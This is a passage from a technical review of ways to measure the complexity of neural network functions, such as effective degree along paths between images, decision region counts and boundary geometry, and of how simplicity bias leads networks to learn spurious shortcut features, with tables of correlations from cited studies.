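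Sampling has to be fine enough to show the difference between the two curves. At t = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, both curves pass through exactly 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A developer who recorded only these values would conclude that both networks are linear along the path.

A curve can also have a low total variation but a high effective degree. The opposite can't happen, because the total variation of a fitted curve is never more than twice its raw effective degree. This limit holds because each T_k crosses a range of 2 exactly k times, which gives it a total variation of 2k. If the output jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the midpoint and is flat elsewhere, its total variation is 0.80, the same as for curve A. But its effective degree has no upper limit, since every further odd degree in the fit adds about 0.5. The effective degree is about 1 with a maximum degree of 3 and about 10 with a maximum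 degree of 40, so effective degrees are comparable only if the maximum degree is the same. A network with sharp class boundaries can also have a high effective degree even if the boundaries are in the right places.

### What the theorem guarantees

A straight path covers very little of the input space, and a complicated function might happen to look simple along it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this doesn't happen for polynomials. They consider two nonzero polynomials in d variables, P₁ and P₂, with degrees D₁ > D₂. They draw the two endpoints of each path independently from the same distribution, which lies within an open region of the input space and has a probability density there. Then, with probability one, the average degree of P₁ along the paths exceeds that of P₂ once there are enough paths.

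The polynomial P(x, y) = xy shows why. It has degree 2. Start at the point (a, b) and move in the direction (v, w), so that the position is (a + αv, b + αw). Along this path,

P = ab + α(aw + bv) + α²vw.

The result has degree 2 unless vw = 0, which happens only when the path is horizontal or vertical. If the two points are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, this has probability zero. In general, the coefficient of the highest power of α is the polynomial's highest-degree part evaluated at the direction of the path. This coefficient is zero only for a set of directions with zero volume, so the output along almost any single path has the polynomial's full degree.

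Real data don't always satisfy the assumption about density, and the paths only show how the function depends on properties that vary in the data. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits are always black. A polynomial that contains the fifth power of a corner pixel and is otherwise linear has degree 5, but it looks linear on every path between two digits because the corner pixel never changes.

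The theorem also concerns the algebraic degree of polynomials, whereas the score used in practice is the effective degree of a polynomial fitted to a network. Zhang and colleagues list an extension beyond polynomial degree as an open problem. The theorem makes it reasonable to choose paths at random, but only experiments support using the score on real networks.

### Functions of known degree

One of these experiments used targets of known degree. Zhang and colleagues trained polynomial networks, which square the values in their hidden layers and so can only compute polynomials. The networks almost perfectly fitted mappings from three inputs to three outputs, such as (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₁x₃) for degree 2. A second set of targets was the same but with every output doubled.

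| Degree of the target | ED | ED, outputs doubled | ED_norm | ED_norm, outputs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The raw and normalised scores both rank the three polynomial degrees correctly when the output scale is the same. The ranking also held for another family of polynomials (Legendre's) and when the outputs were compressed to one or two dimensions. But the raw score can rank mappings wrongly when their output scales differ. A linear mapping with doubled outputs scores 1.34, more than the 1.17 of the undoubled quadratic mapping. Doubling the outputs hardly changes the normalised score.

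The values are useful for comparing functions, but they do not estimate the true degree, since a mapping of degree 5 has a normalised score of only 1.17.

### Correlation with the generalisation gap

The main test of effective degree is whether it tracks overfitting in ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 and ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network in 27 configurations, combining three batch sizes, three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and averaged the results over three random seeds. They also examined versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet.

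They compared effective degree with the norm of the weights and with two forms of sharpness. The adaptive form scales the change made to each weight by that weight's size, so it is less affected by rescaling the weights in ways that leave the network's function the same. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with the generalisation gap, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and a negative value means a higher score goes with a smaller gap.

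| Networks | Effective degree | Sharpness | Adaptive sharpness | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 | −0.47 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| CLIP, ImageNet, with mixup | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| CLIP, ImageNet, without mixup | 0.71 | −0.73 | −0.38 | weak (0.40 in size) |

Effective degree is the only measure with a positive correlation in every group. Sharpness works well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the sharper networks had smaller gaps. Effective degree's advantage is mostly that its correlation keeps the same sign. On ViT-Tiny, the weight norm is nearly as informative if one knows in advance that its correlation is negative, and so is sharpness for CLIP without mixup.

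The correlations are somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues report the best variant of each measure. For effective degree, they tried the raw score on probabilities and the normalised score on logits. On ImageNet they also tried compressing the outputs to 1, 3 or 10 dimensions. Sharpness depends on how far the weights are moved, and they tried three distances for the ordinary form and five for the adaptive one. The weight norm has only one version. Choosing the best variant requires knowing the gaps, and a developer who needs the prediction doesn't know them.

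In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that sharpness over larger weight changes often explains the gap much better than sharpness over infinitely small ones. Pairing sharpness with a complexity measure also worked well in many settings, most reliably when the complexity measure depended on the function instead of the weights. Their function-based measure is the overall size of the logits on a fixed set of inputs. This supports measuring functions, but the table compares effective degree only with single measures, so a well-chosen pair might do better.

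The two CLIP groups differ in whether training used *mixup*, which trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. Mixup therefore affects the output on the same kind of path used to measure effective degree. It shifts both the score and the gap, so Zhang and colleagues split the results by recipe to avoid distorting the correlations. The results support using effective degree to rank networks trained with the same recipe, but not to compare a network trained with mixup to one trained without it.

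The CIFAR-10 networks were also unusually overfitted. The ResNet18 gaps ranged from about 15 to 35 points, while a well-tuned ResNet18 has a gap of about 5. The learning rate varied by a factor of 100, and the weight decay was very weak, at most 0.00001. Much of the spread in the gap may therefore come from the learning rate, which Dherin and colleagues found also affects how steep the function is near the data. If so, any measure that responds to the learning rate would do well. A harder test would compare good networks that share a learning rate. The weak weight decay may also have put the weight norm at a disadvantage, since Cheng and colleagues found that the norm can work well when networks train with weight decay and stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm.

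### Paths between images of noise

To check whether the endpoints need to be real images, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with images of random pixels and measured the ResNet18 networks again. The score's correlation with the gap fell from 0.99 to 0.92, which means it left 15% of the variation in the gap unexplained instead of 2%.

Real images strengthen the correlation, but most of it doesn't depend on them. The networks here that vary irregularly between photographs evidently also vary irregularly between images of noise. This makes the score easier to use when no data are available, as with a downloaded model. It also means that a strong correlation doesn't prove the score has found irregularities where they matter to users. But when Zhang and colleagues used effective degree as a training penalty, random endpoints removed its benefit entirely.

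### Paths within a class and between classes

An average over random pairs of images mixes paths between images of the same class, where the output should stay constant, with paths between images of different classes, where it has to change. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about nine in ten random pairs have different classes. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes, nearly all do.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured paths within a class and paths between classes separately. On CIFAR-10, they drew 200 pairs of validation images from each class and 200 from each of the 45 combinations of two classes. They computed the network's output probabilities at 50 to 100 points along most paths and scored the network by the share of the total Fourier strength above a fixed frequency. They first tested the method on artificial functions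 with known frequencies, and the score rose with the frequency, as expected.

The outputs of more accurate networks had lower frequencies on paths between data points in the same class and higher frequencies on paths between data points in different classes. This pattern held whether accuracy improved through longer training, a better network design, more training images, better data augmentation, or training a second network to imitate the first. It suggests that a good classifier's output is smooth inside each class and changes quickly at the boundaries.

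On ImageNet, frequencies between classes still rose during training, but frequencies within classes fell in some networks and rose in others. ResNet-50 had higher frequencies within classes whose images differ a lot from each other. A high frequency within a class can therefore reflect real variety among its images as well as overfitting.

These results are hard to reconcile with those for effective degree. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that better networks vary at higher frequencies on paths between classes. Most of Zhang and colleagues' paths also run between classes, yet the networks with higher effective degree generalised worse. The two groups compared different networks, and a network's test accuracy is not the same as its generalisation gap. The Fourier transform may also contribute. On a path between classes, the probabilities differ at the two ends, and the transform turns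 this difference into high frequencies. The difference is larger for more confident networks, so their scores could be higher even if the curve between the ends is no more irregular.

No experiment has yet shown which explanation is right. Until one does, it's safer to report paths within a class separately from paths between classes, because a rise in the overall average could come from cleaner boundaries or from erratic behaviour within classes.

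The best level of variation also depends on the dataset. Teney and colleagues trained networks on 16 tabular datasets and plotted test accuracy against total variation. The most accurate networks had low total variation on some datasets and high on others. In tabular data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the correct answer, and a smooth function would fail to capture it.

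### Blends that never occur

Most blends are unnatural images, so a network's output could fluctuate on them even if it makes no errors on the photographs its users take, or stay smooth even if it makes many. In the networks tested, fluctuations on blends and errors on real images often occur together, but the correlations can't rule out exceptions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest replacing the straight line with a path through realistic images, which an image generator could supply. The results would then also depend on the generator, and flaws in its images could be mistaken for flaws in the network.

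Text has no direct equivalent of a blended pixel, since there is no word halfway between "doctor" and "lawyer". Language models first convert each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Zhang and colleagues blend these lists instead:

h(α) = α·E(x₁) + (1 − α)·E(x₂),

where E(x) contains the embeddings of sentence x, including information about word positions. The rest of the network then processes the blend as if it came from a real sentence.

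Two language models can give the same answer to every possible sentence and still get different scores, because they can place words differently in their embeddings. This weakens the main advantage of a function-level diagnostic. There is also less evidence that the score is informative for text. Zhang and colleagues used embedding paths to train language models but did not report whether the score correlated with those models' generalisation gap. Outside image classification, the only ordinary network they tracked was a small one that learned modular arithmetic and generalised long after memorising its training examples.

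### Scores that change while predictions stay the same

Doubling a network's logits doubles its raw effective degree and its total variation, although every predicted class stays the same. Converting logits to probabilities keeps the output between 0 and 1, but both measures still depend on confidence. On the path from x = −1 to x = 1 in the scanner example, the raw effective degree of sigmoid(kx) is k/4, the slope at the switch, if the maximum degree is high enough. It rises from 0.5 for k = 2 to 2.5 for k = 10, while the total variation rises from 0.76 to almost 1. Effective degree detects the steep switch that the derivative at the data points missed, but it makes the more confident network look five times as complex even though both networks make identical predictions.

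The normalised score removes the effect of doubling, but adding the same constant to all logits still changes the score, even though the probabilities and predictions stay the same. This happens because the constant changes c₀, which is part of the denominator. For example, a logit that follows 0.5 + 0.4·T₁(t) has a normalised score of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, and adding 1 lowers it to 0.4/1.9 = 0.21. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem in their own measure by first subtracting the average logit from every logit, and the same step would work here.

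Both problems arise because the scores use numerical outputs. A score based only on the predicted classes would have neither.

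## Counting decision regions and measuring their boundaries

Doubling every logit or adding the same constant to each doesn't change a score computed only from predicted classes. The best-studied score of this kind is the *region count*, the number of connected areas with one predicted class in a slice of the input space.

### From labels on a grid to a count

Two inputs belong to the same *decision region* if a continuous path joins them and the network predicts the same class everywhere along it. Li and colleagues require the path to stay inside a chosen slice, such as the line between two training images or the triangle spanned by three. The network's region count is the average number of decision regions over many randomly drawn slices. The procedure for one slice is:

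1. Draw two training images for a line, or three for a triangle.
2. Blend them in evenly spaced proportions. Li and colleagues use 200 blends on a line and a grid of 30 by 30 for a triangle.
3. Record the predicted class of every blend.
4. Pick any blend, mark it, and keep marking neighbours with the same class until there are none left. The marked blends are one region.
5. Start again from an unmarked blend, and stop when every blend belongs to a region.

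Suppose a small grid has these predicted classes:

```
A A A B B
A C A B B
A A A A B
A A B B B
```

It contains three regions, one for each letter. The second row on its own is a line with four regions (A, C, A and B), because its two stretches of A connect only through the rows above and below.

A grid can miss a region that fits between its points, but when Li and colleagues went from 50 to 500 points per line, the average region count rose only from 2.74 to 2.78. The number of lines mattered more. The average was 2.24 with 10 lines, 2.78 with 100, and 2.79 with 500.

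Unlike the linear regions whose density Patel and Montúfar measured, a decision region ends only where the predicted class changes.

### Fragmentation at the interpolation threshold

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) introduced the count as a "fragmentation score" in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, using planes through three training images. They wanted to study how a learned function changes during double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets wider. The error peaks near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the network can first fit all of its training examples. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), a review of the theory, describes wrong training labels as a major contributor to double descent.

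Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 twice at each of many widths, once with correct labels and once with 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. They set the width with a number k, which is 64 in the standard network. With the wrong labels, test error and the region count both peaked at k = 10. In pictures of the slices, the regions broke up into many small fragments at this width and became smooth again by k = 20.

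Wrong labels could produce extra regions in two ways. To fit a car mislabelled as a frog, a network needs a patch of "frog" around that image, which could cause errors on nearby test images. The boundaries could also oscillate more than fitting the data requires. To find out which matters more, Somepalli and colleagues measured the distance from an image, in a random direction, at which the predicted class changes. From k = 10 upwards, this distance grew even for the mislabelled images. The wrong patches were therefore getting larger while test error was falling, which suggests that the unnecessary oscillations cause most of the peak.

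The fragments also changed from one training run to the next. Somepalli and colleagues trained networks of the same width from different random starting weights and compared their predicted classes across the slices. Agreement was high for narrow and wide networks but dropped near the threshold. Even away from the threshold, two standard ResNet-18 networks with a test accuracy of about 95% gave the same class to only 84% of the blends.

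The number of decision regions doesn't always rise and fall with the test error. With correct labels, the count still peaked slightly near k = 7, but the variation between runs was too weak to produce a second peak in the test error. Very narrow networks have few regions but make many errors because they are too small to fit the data. A low count is therefore a better sign of a small generalisation gap than of high accuracy.

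### Region count and the generalisation gap

To test whether the region count is linked to the generalisation gap, Li and colleagues trained three types of image network (ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18) on CIFAR-10, each with 27 combinations of three learning rates, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay. The region count on lines had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap within each type and 0.93 across all three types together.

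Higher learning rates and smaller batches both led to fewer regions and smaller gaps. The settings span the same hundredfold range of learning rates as the tests of effective degree, so the high correlation may partly reflect the learning rate.

The result held up well when Li and colleagues changed the measurement. They extended the comparison to nine types of network and to slices with two to five dimensions, and the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet. Lines that started at a training image and ran in a random direction also gave correlations of at least 0.78. The result for lines is a little surprising, because Somepalli and colleagues found very plain regions far from the data, where one of their networks, a DenseNet, labelled every image of random pixels they tried as a bird.

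Counts ranged from about 2 to 20 regions per line across different types of network, so a count of 5 could be high for one type and low for another. When Li and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped images to the training data, the counts fell somewhat and the accuracy rose considerably, so networks trained with and without these images followed different curves.

The count is also unreliable early in training. Li and colleagues followed the 27 ResNet18 settings over 200 passes through the training data:

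| Passes through the data | Correlation between count and gap | Average gap (points) | Average region count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.53 | 11.2 | 3.14 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 7.3 | 3.02 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 18.2 | 3.10 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 30.4 | 3.25 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 31.6 | 3.26 |

After 20 passes, the networks with more regions had smaller gaps. From then on, the average number of regions rose by only 4% while the average gap almost tripled. A developer watching the average count during training would have seen little sign of the overfitting, even though the count ranked the finished networks almost perfectly.

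All these correlations are with the gap measured on new data from the same source as the training data. Li and colleagues mention distribution shift as one of their topics but report no experiment on it, so their results don't show whether a low count predicts good performance on data from other sources.

### Why a high learning rate could reduce the count

Li and colleagues also prove that a high learning rate limits the number of regions in a simple case, a ReLU network with two layers of weights that chooses between two classes by the sign of its single output. The proof links the number of regions to the number of active units, then to sharpness, and then to the learning rate.

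Along a straight line, the signal into each unit of the hidden layer changes at a constant rate, so each unit can switch on or off at most once. Between switches, the output is a straight line too. If the predicted class changes from positive to negative and back again, the output must bend, which requires a switch. Li and colleagues show that every region beyond the second needs a different unit that is active at one end of the line and inactive at the other. If n(x) is the number of units active at input x, the region count between two inputs therefore satisfies

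R(x₁, x₂) ≤ n(x₁) + n(x₂) + 2.

Active units also make the training loss more sensitive to the weights. With N training examples, each an input vector of length at least r, the sharpness is at least r²/N² times the number of active units summed over the examples. Many active units therefore require high sharpness, while few are possible at any sharpness.

The learning rate η comes in through an empirical regularity called the "edge of stability". During gradient descent, sharpness often settles at around 2/η, and the theorem assumes that it does. A higher learning rate then means lower sharpness, which limits the number of active units and, in turn, the number of regions. The average count over pairs of training examples is at most of the order of

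N / (r²η).

The theorem explains the direction of the effect but not the size of the counts. If the sharpness is exactly 2/η, the proof gives an upper bound of 4N/(r²η) + 2 regions per line. With N = 50,000 examples, r² = 1,000 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the bound is about 2,000, far above the 2 to 20 regions in the experiments. The factor N can't be removed without further assumptions, because N points on a line with alternating labels need N regions. The proof also doesn't cover the deep networks in the experiments.

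### A harder test

The experiments on learning rate and batch size do not show whether the count works for a more varied collection of networks. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* using the PGDL benchmark, a public collection of trained image networks. The benchmark has eight tasks. Each task contains networks of one family trained on the same data, and a measure must rank these networks by their generalisation gap.

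Before turning to the benchmark, Mouton and colleagues repeated the double-descent experiment with a smaller type of network and 10% wrong labels. The region count again followed the test error as width changed, and it followed the validation error during training after the first pass through the data. These results are more encouraging than the almost flat averages in Li and colleagues' table, though the networks and labels were different.

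On the benchmark, they compared the count with two measures of area. One, *foreign-class coverage*, is the share of the slice where the network predicts a class that none of the three images has. The table shows Kendall's correlation between each ranking and the true ranking. The correlation is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed ranking.

| Benchmark task | Region count | Foreign-class coverage |
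|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The count is informative in most tasks, but much less so than a correlation of 0.98 would suggest. Leaving ties aside, a Kendall correlation of 0.5 means that the count puts three out of four pairs of networks in the right order. In task 7 it manages about two out of three, and in task 1 it gets most pairs wrong. (Kendall's correlation is usually lower than the ordinary kind on the same data, so part of the difference from Li and colleagues' results is a matter of scale.)

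Area does better than the count in six of the eight tasks, probably because the count ignores region size. A slice with three specks of foreign classes that together cover 1% of it has four regions, while a slice with one foreign region covering 40% has two. Foreign-class coverage ranks the second slice higher.

The benchmark's official score measures how much information a ranking gives about the generalization gap beyond what the training settings already give. On the four tasks reserved for final testing, the region count scored 17.0 and foreign-class coverage 25.9. Constrained margin, a measure based on the distance from inputs to the decision boundary, scored highest at 27.3.

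Nobody has explained why the count fails in task 1. Counting regions in the network's last hidden layer instead of its input space raised the correlation in task 1 to 0.68, but made it much worse in most other tasks. This count also depends on how the network represents images internally, so it is not a function-level diagnostic.

It is also unclear why regions fragment. Mouton and colleagues checked whether large weights were responsible, but the norms of the weights changed smoothly with width and didn't peak where the region count did. The average size of the weights in the two earliest layers did rise around that point, but it also rose with correct labels, when there was less fragmentation. Without a known cause, it's hard to predict which other groups of networks the count will rank badly.

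### Pieces in a slice, one region in the full space

Two patches that are separate in a slice may belong to the same region in the full input space, just as a straight line across a horseshoe passes through metal twice although the horseshoe is a single piece. But a single connected patch in a slice always lies within one region, because any path inside the slice is also a path in the full space.

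Recent evidence suggests that much of the fragmentation in slices is of this kind. Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that a nearly straight path could often join two images with the same predicted class without the class changing along the way. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, also looked for holes in the regions. A region is *simply connected* if it is in one piece and every loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. A solid ball is simply connected, but a doughnut isn't, because a loop around its hole can't shrink to a point without leaving the doughnut.

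For each test, they joined four images with the same predicted class into a loop that stayed inside that class, then tried to fill the loop with a surface that also stayed inside it. The initial surface was a direct blend of the four images. If the network predicted another class anywhere on a grid of test points, the program divided the surface into four patches and moved any new corner with the wrong class back into the right one. It repeated this on each patch until the patch either passed its own grid check or was so small that its corners, all in the right class, differed by at most half a brightness level per pixel.

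The program filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet classifiers. The initial blend worked unchanged in only 6.5% of cases for DenseNet-121, the lowest of the six, and 41.5% for Swin-T, the highest. Most blends therefore contained points assigned to other classes, but a curved surface could go around them. A high region count in a slice is better read as a sign that regions are bent or dented than as proof that the class consists of many separate pieces.

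The program checks separate points, so it can miss a narrow hole, and 6,000 successes don't prove that every loop in these networks can shrink. It did correctly fail to fill a loop around an artificial hole when the hole was at least as large as the program's resolution limit. In another test, on CIFAR-100, it filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. Swaminathan and Akgün had adjusted the random networks' outputs to keep the networks from predicting one class for nearly everything. Surfaces may exist for the other 643 loops, since the program only failed to find them within its limits.

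If good networks all have one connected region per class, counting regions in the full input space would not help rank them. Counting regions within slices of that space is informative, but the count depends on how one draws the slices.

Slices also show very little of each region's extent. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat slices of a CIFAR-10 network's input space for images that the network confidently assigned to a chosen class, adding dimensions to the slices until the search usually succeeded. For each of the ten classes, fewer than 72 of the 3,072 dimensions were enough. By their definition, the confident part of each class therefore has an effective dimension of more than 3,000.

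More accurate and more robust networks had regions of higher dimension. So although a good network tends to have few regions in a slice, those regions extend in more directions in the full space. Fort and colleagues' measure requires a minimum confidence, so doubling the logits can change it but does not change the region count.

### The size and bending of the boundary

Another approach is to measure the boundary between regions. A boundary that winds back and forth has a larger surface area than a smooth one, even if both separate the same number of regions.

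*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates the size of this surface from the share of random inputs that lie close to it. For example, in a square with sides of length 1, about 2% of the area lies within 0.01 of a straight boundary of length 1. For a winding boundary of length 3, the share is about 6%, as long as its bends aren't too tight. The same idea works in thousands of dimensions, where a grid would be impossible. An input counts as close to the boundary if a small change designed to alter the prediction changes the predicted class.

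Burfitt and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10) with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Among convolutional networks, which are designed for images, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate. In fully connected networks, the relationship varied with the dataset and the training algorithm, so a small boundary doesn't always indicate good generalisation.

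The method can also underestimate the boundary of an overtrained network. It uses derivatives to choose the small change, and Burfitt and colleagues found that after long training many of these derivatives were zero to within the computer's precision, especially away from the data. The change then fails to cross a boundary even if one is nearby. Overconfidence can therefore affect the measurement, even though the boundary itself depends only on the predicted classes.

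*Curvature* describes how sharply the boundary bends at a point, and is zero where the boundary is flat. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Starting from a test image, they looked for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on. They found the boundary stayed close to the image in dozens of directions.

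Curvature was similar in networks with different designs and different test accuracies. Adversarial training changed it much more, flattening the boundary and moving it further from the images. Measuring curvature therefore seems more useful for studying resistance to deliberately altered images than for finding overfitting. Paiton and colleagues did not test whether curvature correlates with the generalisation gap, and a link might still appear in a larger set of networks trained in the same way.

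### What the count leaves out

The region count ignores every change in the output that doesn't alter the predicted class. Consider a path between two images of the same class, in a problem with two classes. The probability of that class is 0.99 at both ends and in the middle, but it may dip twice in between:

| Lowest probability in the two dips | Region count | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (no dips) | 1 | 0 |
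| 0.51 | 1 | 1.92 |
| 0.49 | 5 | 2.00 |

A network whose output dips twice, almost far enough to change its prediction, has one decision region, the same as a network with constant output. Lowering the dips by another 0.02 raises the count to 5, although total variation barely changes. The straight and wavy curves with the same endpoints in the previous section also have two regions each.

Counting regions and measuring their boundaries ignores the scale of the logits, so it misses fluctuations in the output that don't change the predicted class. Developers who care about probabilities, for example because doctors will see them, also need a measure of the numerical output. If only the predicted class matters, the fluctuations may be harmless, but they can also be a sign that a small change in the input or training data would create new regions.

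The count also makes no use of the correct labels. The network that uses sigmoid(kx) to predict fractures from the scanner model changes its prediction once between x = −1 and x = 1, whatever the value of k. It therefore has two regions on that path, the minimum when the predicted classes at the two ends differ. A network that correctly recognises fractures from the bones also needs at least two regions between an X-ray with a fracture and one without.

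## Why a simple function can be one that relies on a shortcut

The network that diagnoses fractures from the scanner model has no more decision regions than one that relies on the bones, and the function it computes may well be simpler. Common networks tend to fit data with simple functions, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. Researchers often use it to explain why large networks don't just memorise their training examples. But if the training data contain a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature, and either is enough to predict the label, a network with this bias will tend to learn the spurious one. Its complexity score and generalisation gap will both be low, so a developer could easily conclude that it has learned the right rule.

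### An example with three inputs

Suppose every example has three inputs, each either +1 or −1, and the correct label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they match. This rule is XOR (exclusive or), and neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label. The third input, x₃, equals the label throughout the training data but is random after the network is deployed.

The functions f = x₃ and f = −x₁x₂ both fit every training example. The table compares their scores when the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common and the paths run between randomly drawn training examples.

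| | Shortcut: x₃ | Core rule: −x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training and ordinary test data | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Average effective degree | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average total variation | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average region count | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy once x₃ is random | 50% | 100% |

The two path scores differ because of paths on which both x₁ and x₂ change sign. The label is the same at both ends of such a path, so x₃ stays constant, while −x₁x₂ goes to zero at the midpoint and returns to its starting value. The predicted class is the same on both sides of the midpoint, so the region counts are equal. The core rule is not simpler than the shortcut by any of the complexity scores.

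### Joined pictures of digits and vehicles

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built an image dataset with the same structure. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car; the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, but telling a 0 from a 1 takes a much simpler function than telling a car from a truck. Other versions used the digits 1 and 4, or replaced the vehicles with aeroplanes and ships.

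The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digits, according to the summary in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Greatly altering the vehicle half of the image, or replacing it with another photograph, didn't change the predictions. Making the networks larger, regularising them, training them adversarially or combining several of them didn't make the predictions depend on the vehicles.

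Shah and colleagues also used artificial data in which they could set the complexity of each feature exactly. Each feature's values fell into separate bands with alternating labels, so a feature with seven bands required a function that switches class six times. One dataset contained a noisy feature with five bands and several noise-free features with seven, any one of which was enough for 100% accuracy. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review, networks used only the simplest feature when every feature allowed perfect accuracy, and still favoured the simplest feature when it allowed only 90% accuracy. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data.

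In 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the image experiment with ViT-Tiny. They trained one network normally and another with a penalty on its effective degree, then randomised one half of the test pictures at a time.

| Test pictures | Normal training | With complexity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.85% | 99.90% |
| Digits randomised | 48.05% | 47.95% |
| Vehicles randomised | 99.85% | 99.90% |

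Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so both networks relied almost entirely on the digits. The penalty didn't reduce this reliance and had little room to increase it. The experiment shows that pushing a network towards simpler functions doesn't necessarily make it use the more complex half of the picture. It doesn't directly show that a network with a shortcut gets a low score, because Zhang and colleagues report the networks' accuracies but not their effective degrees.

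A network can still contain information about the vehicles. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* finds that the strongest components of trained networks respond to the CIFAR half. A function-level diagnostic can't detect this, because the information has no effect on the output.

The joined pictures also make the problem unusually easy to study, because each feature has its own half of the image. In an ordinary X-ray, nobody can divide the image into the scanner's effects and the bones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers used artificial datasets like the joined pictures because they had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defines simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

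### Simple functions before any training

Simplicity bias could come from gradient descent or from the network's design. To separate the two, Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks with all weights drawn at random in *Neural Redshift*. They measured each function's complexity by its average frequency, its average polynomial degree, and how much a standard compression method shortened the list of its outputs. The three measures agreed closely.

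Almost every ReLU network with random weights computed a simple function, regardless of the network's depth or the size of its weights. Such networks can represent complex functions, but only with finely adjusted weights that are very unlikely to occur at random.

Complexity depended most on the *activation function*, the formula, such as ReLU, that each unit applies to its input. With sine or tanh, an S-shaped curve, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Multiplying internal signals together, as language models do in their attention layers, also raised complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered it. The width of the network made no difference.

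Teney and colleagues then tested whether this bias affects which feature a network learns. They placed a coloured band next to each handwritten digit and trained networks to predict a number proportional to both the digit and the colour's intensity. They varied the complexity of the untrained networks by multiplying the input to every activation function by a constant. With a small constant, the networks learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digits was highest at an intermediate value of the constant.

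A bias towards complexity therefore doesn't prevent shortcuts in every case. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency, and it was practically useless. Most of their networks were small, and they note that their findings don't rule out a further bias from gradient descent.

### A proof that the spurious feature comes first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that such a bias can arise during training. The data follow the three-input example, except that the spurious input x₃ disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples, and d − 3 further inputs contain only random noise. The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and it trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step.

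The spurious feature, x₃, has an advantage from the start because, when the weights are small, training strengthens each input's weight according to how strongly that input correlates with the label. The average of x₃y is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if 10% of the examples are exceptions. The average of x₁y is zero, because x₁y = −x₂ and x₂ is equally often +1 and −1. The average of x₂y is zero for the same reason, so a unit gains from XOR only if it already combines x₁ and x₂.

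The proof then follows each unit through three stages:

1. **Alignment.** The unit's weight on x₃ and its outgoing weight quickly take the same sign, so the unit pushes the prediction in the direction of x₃.
2. **Growth.** With a learning rate of η and starting weights of size θ, each step increases the weight on x₃ by about η(|w| + θ), where w is its current value. The part of the unit that detects XOR can also grow exponentially, but the constant term in its growth is smaller by a factor of about √d. The weight on x₃ therefore gets a large head start, and soon determines nearly all predictions.
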